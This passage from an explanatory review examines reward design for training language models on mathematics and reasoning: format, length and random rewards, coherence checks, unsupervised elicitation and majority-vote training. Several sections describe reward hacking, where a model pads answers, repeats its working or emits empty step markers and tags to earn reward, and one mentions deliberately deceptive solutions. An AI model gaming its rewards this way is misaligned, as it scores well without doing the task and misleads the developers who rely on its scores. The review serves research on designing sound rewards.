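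| DeepSeekMath-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 13.1 | 101% | 105% |
| Mistral (Mathstral-7B) | 23.6 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 32.9 | 44% | 88% |

The gains are still large for a method that uses no answers. But rewarding format alone helps Llama and Mistral much less than the smaller Qwen models, and training with the answer key still works clearly better on the largest model. All six models had also been trained on a great deal of mathematics beforehand. Xin and colleagues expect limited gains where a base model isn't already strong at the task.

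### Random rewards work too, on some models

A rise in the score is poor evidence that format and length track correctness if a random reward produces similar gains. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave each of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers a reward of 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Rewarding only answers that matched a known wrong label added 24.1 points. Rewarding any response with a non-empty `\boxed{}` expression, a test of format alone, added 13.8 points, less than the random reward.

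A random reward has a J of 0, so a policy trained on it should drift without direction. Rewards unrelated to correctness nearly always left the scores of Llama and OLMo models flat or lower, which is roughly what that predicts. So the improvement in Qwen must come from something other than information in the reward. Shao and colleagues propose that GRPO amplifies habits the model already has, and that some of Qwen's habits happen to be good.

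One such habit is writing Python. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model could not run it and wrote down the output it expected. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training on any of the uninformative rewards raised the share with code to about 90% or more. Across all the rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code.

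Shao and colleagues then made the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15.0 points. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. When they gave the format reward only to answers without Python, it stopped improving Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reward for wrong labels still worked on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so writing code can't be the only useful habit. They suggest reduced repetition as another.

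Rewarding the word "python" raised Qwen2.5-Math's accuracy because its answers with code were more often correct than its other answers. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the same reward brought accuracy close to zero.

### How clipping can favour likely words

Shao and colleagues trace the increase in code under random rewards to GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one round of training can change a token's probability. Random rewards make positive and negative advantages equally likely. Once a token's probability rises above the allowed range, positive advantages have no further effect, but negative ones still lower it. Below the range, only positive advantages have an effect, and they raise the probability.

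*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequence with a band of 20% either side of a token's starting probability. A token that starts at 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6 before either correction applies, and the corrections roughly cancel out. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper edge is 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so the downward correction never applies, and on average the token becomes more likely. Over many tokens, this makes the model do more of what it already tends to do.

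When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, though it still rose or fell by chance in some runs. They left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their paper, but in the February 2026 revision they present clipping bias as the explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a more limited account, in which clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is and provides little learning signal.

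Clipping can't explain the results for format and length. Xin and colleagues made one update per batch of answers, so the policy being updated was the one that had produced the answers, and clipping should rarely have applied. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with clipping switched off, it still averaged 55.0%. This is compatible with Shao and colleagues' account, because a format check has a positive J at the start, which gives training a direction without clipping.

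### The starting score was too low

A gain also depends on the score before training, and for Qwen2.5-Math-7B that score varies greatly with the prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared seven popular papers on reinforcement learning with official or standardised evaluations of the same models. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than a correctly evaluated untrained one. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of Shao and colleagues' paper, gives two starting scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 49.4% and 64.3%. Measured from 64.3%, random rewards add 6.5 points, rewards for correct answers add 14.2, and the format reward adds nothing.

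Wu and colleagues identify a likely cause in Qwen's official chat template, which uses markers to separate the instructions, the user's message and the model's reply. The template lowered the greedy MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model not fine-tuned for dialogue, by 21.6 points. Without the template, the untrained model scored about as well as the model Xin and colleagues had trained on format alone.

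| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with the chat template | 50.8% | Xin and colleagues |
| Untrained, without the template | 72.2% | Wu and colleagues |
| Trained on random rewards | 70.8% | Shao and colleagues |
| Trained on format | 72.6% | Xin and colleagues |
| Trained on the answer key | 74.6% | Xin and colleagues |
| Trained on format and length | 76.8% | Xin and colleagues |

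These scores come from separate evaluations, so differences of a point or two mean little. But the gap between the first two rows is as large as the entire benefit of format training. Even adding a passage of meaningless text to the prompt can close most of that gap. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points this way.

### Memorised problems and fresh sums

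Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had also seen the benchmark problems before. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the correct answer 53.6% of the time. The corresponding rates for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2.0% correctly.

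To test the rewards on problems that no model could have memorised, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions from whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five operations each, or on 700 with ten, and used another 300 for validation. Exact matches were too rare to learn from, because many answers are long decimals, so the reward for correctness depended on how close the model came:

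r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + 10⁻⁶), 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. With this reward, performance improved steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and reversing the correct signal quickly destroyed the model's ability. With five operations, Wu and colleagues saw slight, unstable gains from random or wrong-label rewards, which they attribute to the model learning the format. Those gains faded with ten operations.

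They conclude that random rewards lead Qwen to retrieve memorised answers. Under every reward they compared, Qwen's answers before and after training overlapped much more on MATH-500 than on the fresh sums. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this conclusion by tracing the switch towards remembered answers to particular layers of the network.

The sums don't completely isolate memorisation, because they are a different kind of problem from those in MATH-500 as well as being new. A long calculation with decimals offers little scope for choosing a better method. Wu and colleagues also did not train on format or length alone. Their experiment therefore shows that random rewards fail on one kind of new problem, but not how a format reward would do on other kinds.

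Xin and colleagues addressed the concern about memorisation by testing on AIME 2025, LiveMathBench and MinervaMath. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in these sets, it could complete almost none of them. The untrained model solved about 26 of the 402 problems. It solved 60 after format training, 67 after training on the answer key and 80 after training on format and length. Memorised benchmark answers can't explain that rise. Adding the length reward helped on AIME 2025 and MinervaMath but not on LiveMathBench.

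These tests used the same chat template as before, so the untrained model may again have scored below its real ability. Xin and colleagues do not report its scores on the three sets without the template. The results therefore show that format training raises scores on unfamiliar problems, but not how much of the rise a better prompt would have produced without training.

### Bringing out an ability and teaching one

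Prompts, code and memorised answers imply different things about Qwen's mathematical ability, but all of them were available to the model before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can raise a score by making a model use an existing ability more reliably, or by teaching it to solve problems it could not solve before. A common way to tell these apart is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts.

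Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 50.8% of MATH-500 in a single greedy attempt and 94.0% with 64 attempts per problem, so it could improve a great deal without learning any new mathematics. After training, the 64-attempt score was 94.0% when the reward was format alone, and 94.4% when it was either the answer key or format and length. Xin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly activates knowledge from earlier training, whichever reward it uses.

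That conclusion fits rewards for format and length better than rewards based on the answer key. On AIME 2024, the untrained model solved 19 of the 30 problems within 64 attempts. The models trained without answers solved 20 and the one trained on the answer key solved 22, though a difference of two or three problems is weak evidence. There is further evidence from Wu and colleagues, who found that on their fresh sums, only training with the correct reward took Qwen2.5-Math-7B past the untrained model's best result from 16 attempts. They attribute this to the model applying its accurate single-step arithmetic to longer calculations. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not pass the same mark even with the correct reward.

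Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen's use of Python rose and stayed high under uninformative rewards. When rewards were based on the answer key, Python use rose at first, then fell as the model became better at solving problems in ordinary language. They take this as a sign that the model learned something from accurate rewards.

In a field without answer keys, a format reward could therefore be an easy way to help a model that already knows the subject but presents its answers badly. Developers would still need some correct answers to find out whether their model fits that description. Xin and colleagues needed them to find out that their method worked and to compare length settings. The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new rewards on several model families and including a random reward as a control. If a format reward does no better than a random one, the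 result is not evidence that format carries useful information.

### Passing the checks without reasoning

The format check does not require the boxed text to answer the question. A policy could pass every time by putting 1 in the box, and earn the full length reward by adding enough filler. Qwen did not learn to do this, probably because it started out solving problems and the reward did not favour replacing its solutions with filler. Its answers could change without affecting the reward, as long as they stayed boxed and the response length stayed the same.

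Some length rewards have lowered accuracy. Xin and colleagues reproduced an earlier design by Chen and colleagues that adds the answer's length, as a fraction of the maximum, to a reward for correctness. Answers grew longer, and by step 54 the length limit cut off 52.9% of them. Accuracy fell sharply, even though the reward included an answer key. A reward curve that only rises with length (p = 1) caused the same problem. With p at 0.1, answers kept getting shorter, and accuracy rose briefly before declining.

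A length reward that peaks at a middle length discourages overlong answers, but a model can still pad an answer up to the peak. In one example from Xin and colleagues, a problem about two dog walkers asks for a nonzero number x. The model sets up the wrong equation and gets 0 instead of 5. It then writes that it will solve the problem "step by step again", and repeats the same equation and result. Xin and colleagues recognise such repetition as a way to exploit the length reward. Across MATH-500, however, repetition dropped within 15 training steps and stayed low, so this was not the model's usual behaviour.

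Some developers try to reward reasoning more directly by looking for signs of it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, includes a sample program that gives an answer 0.2 points for containing "Step" or "Therefore" and 0.3 for having a final result that the program can find. "Therefore, the answer is 7", with the 7 in a box, earns all 0.5 points on every question. The textbook adds these points to a reward of 1 for a correct answer, so a correct answer still earns more than a wrong one, but the 0.5 points alone would not distinguish them.

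*Datarus-R1* (2025), which describes a model for data analysis, uses a more elaborate version. The model gets a larger reward the earlier it places a tag that opens a step. It also gets fixed bonuses for tags that mark a thought, an action, the action's input and the end of the analysis. The thought tag has the largest bonus, 0.8, because the model's developers consider reasoning critical. But the program checks only for the tag, so an empty thought gets the same bonus as a careful one.

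Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, a project on clinical reasoning, counted the steps. Their optional reward is

r = min(1, k/3)

where k is the number of step markers in the model's reasoning, including numbered items, bullet points and transition words. Three markers earn the full reward. For the question about twelve pens at three for £2, a model could write "Step 1: one pen costs £2. Step 2: there are twelve pens. Step 3: the total is £24." This earns 1, while "Four sets of three at £2 each cost £8" earns 0. Nagar and colleagues combined the step count with a detailed rubric and a penalty for repeated phrases, which would not catch the wrong answer about the pens because its three steps are all different. They found the step count useful for stabilising a model with 1.5 billion parameters early in training, but not for one with 8 billion.

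## Can logical coherence show that an answer is true?

Counting steps rewards reasoning for how it looks. A stricter check would test whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether the answer follows from them all. It would reject three numbered steps that have nothing to do with one another, but it would still accept the answer of £24 for the twelve pens, because that answer follows correctly from a misread price.

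### Four properties of a reasoning step

The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) distinguishes four properties of a reasoning step. A step is grounded if it is faithful to the question and any documents supplied with it. It is valid if it contains no error, which usually means that it follows from earlier steps or at least doesn't contradict them. It is coherent if earlier steps supply everything it relies on. It is useful if it helps reach the correct answer.

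A good solution to the pen problem is "Twelve pens make four sets of three. Each set costs £2. Four times £2 is £8." For each property, the table gives an example of a step that lacks it, though a step can lack several at once.

| Faulty step | What it lacks | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Each pen costs £2." | Groundedness | The question gives £2 as the price of three pens. |
| "Four times £2 is £6." | Validity | The multiplication is wrong. |
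| "Multiply £2 by four", with no mention of sets | Coherence | The step is correct, but nothing explains where the four comes from. |
| "Twelve is an even number." | Utility | This is true but has no bearing on the price. |

Most work on rewards uses "coherence" more broadly, to cover validity as well, and the word has that broader meaning from here on.

A valid argument with true premises always has a true conclusion, but a valid argument can have false premises. This chain starts from one: "Albert Einstein was born in 1889. He lived for 76 years. He therefore died in 1965." The addition is right and the conclusion follows, but Einstein was born in 1879 and died in 1955. The three sentences are consistent with each other, so a reader needs outside information to find the mistake.

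A model can also reason badly and still give the right answer, perhaps by guessing it directly from the question. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark in which as many as 51.8% of correct answers to olympiad-level mathematics problems came with invalid reasoning.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, found a similar separation between coherence and correctness in engineering tasks. When language models chose settings for a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, they could observe little of what the hardware was doing. Their choices worked 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. When they tuned the settings for training a machine-learning model, they could observe more, and their explanations were right 30 points more often than their choices worked. The explanations were coherent in both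 tasks, so coherence did not indicate whether the choice or the explanation was wrong. The study covered only two domains, and the 61-point difference between the two gaps has a 95% interval of 33 to 91 points.

### What a coherence check catches

Coherence is better at exposing errors than at confirming truths. If an answer includes the claims that a drug raises blood pressure and that it lowers it, at least one is false, and a checker can detect this without any knowledge of pharmacology. Similarly, a model that assigns a 60% chance to rain tomorrow and a 60% chance to no rain has made a mistake, because the two must add up to 100%. A checker can also catch a final answer that the reasoning doesn't support, such as £24 after working that gives £8.

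None of these checks can identify which statement is wrong. Changing either of two contradictory statements restores consistency, but changing the true one makes the answer worse. A check that compares statements two at a time can also miss a contradiction. Suppose an answer states that Ann is older than Ben, Ben is older than Cal, and Cal is older than Ann. Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three.

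*What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang et al., 2025) examines how closely coherence is related to correct answers, using 100 model-written solutions to school-level word problems from GSM8K. Half of the solutions contained at least one invalid step. Experts in mathematics education marked every step for relevance (whether it was grounded in the question and addressed a necessary part of it) and for coherence with the steps before it. Among the solutions with an invalid step, those whose steps were all relevant and coherent reached the correct final answer 52% of the time, compared with 24% for the others.

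Checking steps for relevance and coherence therefore gives some information about whether the answer is right, although the sample had only about 50 flawed solutions and the result doesn't separate coherence from relevance. But 48% of the flawed solutions that passed both checks still ended in a wrong answer. Do and colleagues also found that when the final answer was wrong, steps scored higher on average for relevance and coherence than for correctness. Some of these solutions stayed coherent until a late mistake, so a reward for coherence would have given them most of the available credit.

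Training would also need a cheaper judge than experts. When Do and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge each step from the question and the earlier steps alone, it agreed with the experts about coherence on 90.3% of the steps in the GSM8K solutions. This figure overstates its ability to find incoherent steps, since most steps were coherent and a judge that approved everything would often agree too. GPT-4o scored 0.77 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives the coherent and incoherent labels equal weight.

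### Rewarding reasoning that supports the answer

Developers who reward coherence usually ask a language model to judge whether the reasoning supports the answer, and add its score to a reward based on known answers. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Judge Before Answer* to train a model to notice false premises in questions about images, such as a question about the driver of a red bus when the bus is blue. The model earned rewards for format and for the correct answer. The judge also rewarded coherent, relevant reasoning that supported the answer, and penalized flawed reasoning.

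The model's overall recognition score rose from 75.9% to 79.5%. But Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on worked examples, and they report no run without the judge's reward, so it is unclear how much the judge contributed. Coherence alone would be a poor reward for this task, because an answer can accept the red bus, reason carefully about its driver, and still be coherent.

Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MOCC-R1*, ran a cleaner comparison. Their model reads a counselling conversation, with video frames, and writes an account of the client's state, a plan and then a reply. A judge scores two relations, each as 1, 0.6, 0.3 or 0. One is whether the conversation supports the account of the client and the plan fits it, and the other is whether the reply carries out the plan. The lower of the two is the consistency score, so a strong plan can't make up for a reply that ignores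 it. The judge never sees what the real counsellor said. A separate outcome reward does use the counsellor's reply, mostly by measuring how similar the model's reply is to it. The final reward is

outcome × (0.5 + 0.5 × consistency)

Zheng and colleagues multiplied the two scores because adding them could over-reward a coherent but poor reply. Suppose one reply has an outcome score of 0.2 and a consistency score of 1, and another has an outcome score of 0.8 and a consistency score of 0. Adding the scores gives 1.2 and 0.8, which ranks the poor reply higher. The formula gives 0.2 and 0.4, so the better reply ranks higher, although its outcome score is halved for inconsistency.

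Training on the outcome reward alone left 43.28% of the outputs inconsistent, and adding the consistency reward cut this to 11.82%, as assessed by a different model from the training judge. One clinical psychologist and two graduate students compared 300 pairs of outputs and preferred the consistency-trained model for helpfulness in 67.2% of comparisons, against 10.3% for the other model. The consistency-trained model's replies were also closer to the counsellors' on most measures, though they matched their emotional reactions less closely.

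This is good evidence that a coherence reward can improve answers when the model is already rewarded for good ones. Part of the benefit may come from groundedness, because the judge also checked the model's account of the client against the conversation. Neither Li and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues trained a model on coherence alone.

### Labels that predict one another

Coherence might carry more information if it extended over thousands of questions instead of the steps of one answer. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It starts with unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and searches for the set of true-or-false labels D with the highest score on

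U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is mutual predictability. For each claim, a pretrained model uses all the other labelled claims to assign a probability to that claim's label, and P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions between pairs of labels, for example when two different answers to one question are both marked true. The number α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D).

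Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposite claims. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether hacking unit tests or writing correct code is more harmless. Consistency requires one claim in each pair to be true, so it allows labelling honesty and correct code as more harmless, but also allows labelling lying and hacking as more harmless. The first labelling scores higher only because it fits the pretrained model's concept of harmlessness.

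There are too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM begins with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, repairing contradictions along the way. It keeps any change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, which helps it undo poor early choices. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on existing labels.

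| Task | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on existing labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this GSM8K solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's judgement per pair) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

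People scored only about 60% on the last task. Wen and colleagues thought the results looked too good to be true, so they repeated the work with the labels removed from the files. One of the researchers also reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

They also used a version of the method to label 5,000 comparisons between replies. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding, where answers are easiest to check. The scores came from another reward model, so they are weaker evidence than the accuracies in the table.

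Logical consistency contributed less to this success than the method's name suggests. Removing it often left the best result unchanged, but made the search more likely to give every claim the same label, which happened almost every time on Alpaca. Wen and colleagues credit most of the success to mutual predictability, which depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" includes a case where its own method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), fails. In each pair of poems, the "better" one was the one that mentioned the sun, but the model was told only to judge which was better. ICM did no better than chance. Labels that follow the sun rule are perfectly consistent, but the model had no reason to arrive at them from its own idea of a good poem. ICM could elicit what the model already knew about arithmetic and common misconceptions, but not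 one person's taste in poems.

### Why pretraining rules out many coherent falsehoods

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers, χ, as the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model gives to the whole set. That joint probability is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on.

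The most coherent set of answers may not contain the answers that are most likely individually. In one example, a model assigns a 30% probability to a person using mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. It assigns 17.5% to each of the four combinations that pair mustard or some other sauce on burgers with ketchup or some other sauce on chips. Mustard is therefore more likely than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup more likely than mayonnaise on chips, by 35% to 30% in each case. Choosing each answer separately could therefore give mustard with ketchup, which has a coherence of log₂ 0.175 = −2.51. The most probable pair is mayonnaise on both, with a coherence of log₂ 0.3 = −1.74.

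They also connect coherence with accuracy. If N randomly chosen questions have known answers, then with probability 1 − δ the accuracy on all questions differs from the accuracy on those N by at most

√((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

A more coherent set has a χ closer to zero, which makes the possible difference between the two accuracies smaller. For a set with a coherence of −100, 1,000 known answers guarantee with 95% confidence that the accuracies differ by at most 32 points, and 10,000 reduce this limit to 10 points. Coherent answers can still be wrong. If a coherent set gets nearly all the known questions wrong, the same formula implies that it probably gets most of the others wrong too.

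Qiu and colleagues' main theorem is about which model to use to measure coherence. Among methods that favour answers with a short description, the best worst-case guarantee comes from using the model whose probabilities are closest to those of the process that generated the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest available. They acknowledge that the theorem shows only how to maximise a lower limit on accuracy, that another method could do better in ordinary cases, and that they ran no direct comparison.

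They then address the objection that a search for coherence could settle on a conspiracy theory, which can be very consistent. They reply that most coherent falsehoods contradict something in the vast amount of text the model saw in pretraining, so these falsehoods start with a low score. They add that stronger reasoning makes hidden contradictions easier to find. They say it is still an open question whether this is enough to single out one best set of answers.

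The reply is convincing for well-documented subjects, and ICM's 90.9% on common misconceptions supports it. But anyone who makes it accepts the main point, because it relies on the answers agreeing with a large outside body of text, not with each other. Qiu and colleagues accept this, and say the supervision enters through the pretrained model. The reply doesn't help when a falsehood appears in the text more often than the truth, or when the text doesn't contain the fact, such as what a particular patient's scan shows.

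The experiments are encouraging but preliminary. In one, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and convincing but incorrect ones. A judge with only 0.6 billion parameters gave higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it scored each solution separately. When it scored how much several solutions to related problems supported one another, the honest ones received higher scores. But GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions on request, and a model trained to satisfy this measure might produce different ones.

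In another experiment, a small Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 GSM8K questions while seeing its other answers. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but finding that round requires the answer key, and taking the highest of 40 fluctuating scores overstates how well the method works. In early trials, the answers sometimes narrowed to a small range that was coherent but inaccurate. Qiu and colleagues reduced this problem by having the model generate half of the new answers without seeing the revised ones. They also found that the text became unnatural after many rounds, and they suggest stopping once accuracy or readability starts to fall, which requires measuring those qualities by other means.

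### A consistency test that falsehoods also pass

An earlier attempt used logical consistency with no help from mutual predictability. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) under the name Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". It then fits a simple probe, a formula that converts the network's internal activity while reading a statement into a probability p that the statement is true. Exactly one of the two statements should be true, so training minimises

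(p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))²

plus a second term that stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth has this structure and that few other features inside a language model are likely to share it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the coherence test. Suppose a probe only detects whether a question mentions an animal. If it does, the probe gives the "yes" statement a probability of 1 and the "no" statement 0. If it doesn't, the probe does the opposite. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and are never near 0.5, so the probe passes the test perfectly. Yet it would assign a probability of 1 to the claim that cats lay eggs and 0 to the claim that Paris is in France.

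The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, since the feature must also be easy to detect in the network's activity. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments and found cases in which CCS and similar methods detected another prominent feature instead of knowledge. They expect future methods to have the same problem, for instance when trying to distinguish a model's knowledge from what a character it is simulating would believe.

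Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to this problem. ICM scored 77.0% on GSM8K, 90.9% on TruthfulQA and 68.0% on Alpaca, compared with 67.0%, 63.0% and 53.0% for the CCS probe. The scoring also favored CCS, which doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", because Wen and colleagues counted whichever direction was more accurate.

Higher accuracy on three benchmarks doesn't remove the difficulty. If every claim in a set contained some prominent feature unrelated to truth, labels that followed that feature would also predict one another. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) identifies this as a risk for the newer methods, and adds that people may be unable to detect the feature. Developers would then see consistent, mutually predictable labels and have no sign that they tracked this feature instead of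 truth.

### Witnesses who agree

Philosophers raised the same problem about human beliefs long before language models existed. Coherentism is the view that a belief is justified by fitting together with a person's other beliefs. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Erik Olsson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two classic objections. The isolation objection is that coherence is internal to a set of beliefs, so it is hard to see how it could be evidence about the world outside them. The alternative-systems objection is that for any coherent set of beliefs there could be another, equally coherent, that contradicts it, as with the solutions that end in £8 and £24. Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience, such as observations.

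But agreement between witnesses does count as evidence in a courtroom. Suppose one of ten suspects is guilty, and each is equally likely to be. A witness names the guilty person half the time and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. If one witness names John, the probability that he is guilty rises from 10% to 50%. If a second witness independently names him, it rises to 90%. Neither witness is very reliable, but two independent witnesses are unlikely to make the same mistake.

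This holds only if each witness has some credibility. If witnesses name a suspect at random, the probability stays at 10% however many of them agree. The witnesses must also be independent, meaning that once the truth about John is fixed, one report doesn't change the probability of the other. If the second witness just repeats the first, the probability stays at 50%.

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that reports need some initial credibility before their agreement can support their truth. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, holding that independent agreement could be enough by itself. Michael Huemer and Olsson later proved that Lewis was right, given the standard probabilistic meaning of independence, so coherence can strengthen existing evidence but can't create it from reports with no initial credibility.

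### When more coherence means less truth

No measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true than a less coherent one, even when the reports come from independent and partly reliable sources. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved this in 2003, and Olsson proved a similar result in 2005. In both proofs, the sources are equally reliable across the sets.

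Bovens and Hartmann's argument uses pairs of sets of claims where the reliability of the sources determines which set is more likely to be true. The two sets below are constructed examples of this effect, with three claims each. The first four rows give the probabilities before any source reports, and the last two give the probability that all three claims are true after three independent sources have each asserted one.

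| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly one false | 0% | 30% |
| Exactly two false | 90% | 0% |
| All three false | 0% | 60% |
| All true, if sources assert a false claim a fifth as often as a true one | 74% | 61% |
| All true, if sources assert a false claim four-fifths as often as a true one | 14.8% | 15.5% |

With reliable sources, the most likely error is a single false claim, which set A rules out. With unreliable sources, two or three false claims together are much more likely than before, and set B is slightly more likely to be true than set A. A measure of coherence depends only on the claims and their initial probabilities, so it ranks the sets the same way in both cases. Whichever set it ranks first, the other is more likely to be true at some level of reliability.

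Olsson's proof needs only two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. It applies to every coherence measure whose value for such a pair depends at all on the initial probabilities. Unlike Bovens and Hartmann, he allows the initial probability of the claim to differ between the cases he compares. Some critics think a fair comparison would hold more things constant. Others, including Huemer, dispute the definition of independence.

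These proofs rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that coherence is useless. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry cites computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which higher coherence went with higher probability in most cases, for almost all of the established measures. That is enough for a coherence check to have a positive J, at least before it is used in training.

### What one model's statements lack

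Language models often meet the condition of being partly reliable. ICM worked because Llama's judgements about arithmetic and misconceptions were better than chance once the search had brought them out. The condition fails where the model has no relevant knowledge, as with the poems about the sun. It is reasonable to assume that two answers by one model to the same question are equally reliable, but less reasonable when the answers are on different subjects, since the model may have much more knowledge of one subject than the other.

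The comparison with witnesses breaks down because the steps of a model's answer are not independent. The model writes each step based on the earlier ones. If it has already written that one pen costs £2, it will almost certainly write that twelve cost £24, whether or not the price is right. ICM also assigns each label based on the others, so its accuracy must come from what the model learned in pretraining rather than from agreement between many independent labels. When developers reward agreement between samples, the model generates each sample without access to the others, but the samples are still not fully independent because the same parameters produce them all.

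Rewarding coherence makes a model's checks even less independent. Before training, a model's second calculation might sometimes disagree with its first and expose a mistake. If disagreement lowers the reward, training favours second calculations that match, including those that repeat an error. A model could learn to end its answer of £24 with "Check: twelve times £2 is £24, as expected." A judge looking for coherence would find another step that agrees with the rest, but the check only repeats the earlier result, so it doesn't make the answer more likely to be right.

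## Does agreement among a model's own answers show that they are right?

Separate attempts at a question are more independent of each other than the steps of one answer are. If 40 of 64 attempts at a sum end in the same number, that number is more likely to be right than the result of a single attempt. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer, is an established way to get better answers from a model without training it. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the vote as a training reward.

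### From votes to rewards

Their method works as follows for each question:

1. The model writes 64 answers.
2. A program extracts the final result from each answer and finds the most common one.
3. That result takes the place of the answer key. An answer that matches it earns 1, and any other answer earns 0.
4. GRPO trains the model on 32 of the 64 answers.

Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL) trains a model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score for a single attempt rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, from 35.6% to 68.1% on AMC and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

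Better formatting probably explains only some of these gains, since 83.4% is well above the 72.2% that Wu and colleagues got from the untrained model without its chat template.

The method depends on the model's prior knowledge. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, its score rose by 45.4 points on the easiest problems and by 16.8 points on the hardest.

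### What the vote does to three problems

Suppose a model attempts three problems, and training continues until it always gives the answer that won the first vote.

| Problem | Correct answer, before | Most common wrong answer, before | Correct answer, after | At least one correct in 16 attempts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 100% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| B | 60% | 25% | 100% | over 99.9% | 100% |
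| C | 20% | 50% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Average | 50% | | 67% | 99% | 67% |

Training raises average accuracy from 50% to 67%, but taking a vote among the untrained model's answers would also have given 67%. The trained model reaches that accuracy in a single attempt, but it now never solves problem C, however many times it is sampled. Before training, 16 attempts at C nearly always included a correct one, which a person or program able to recognise it could have picked out.

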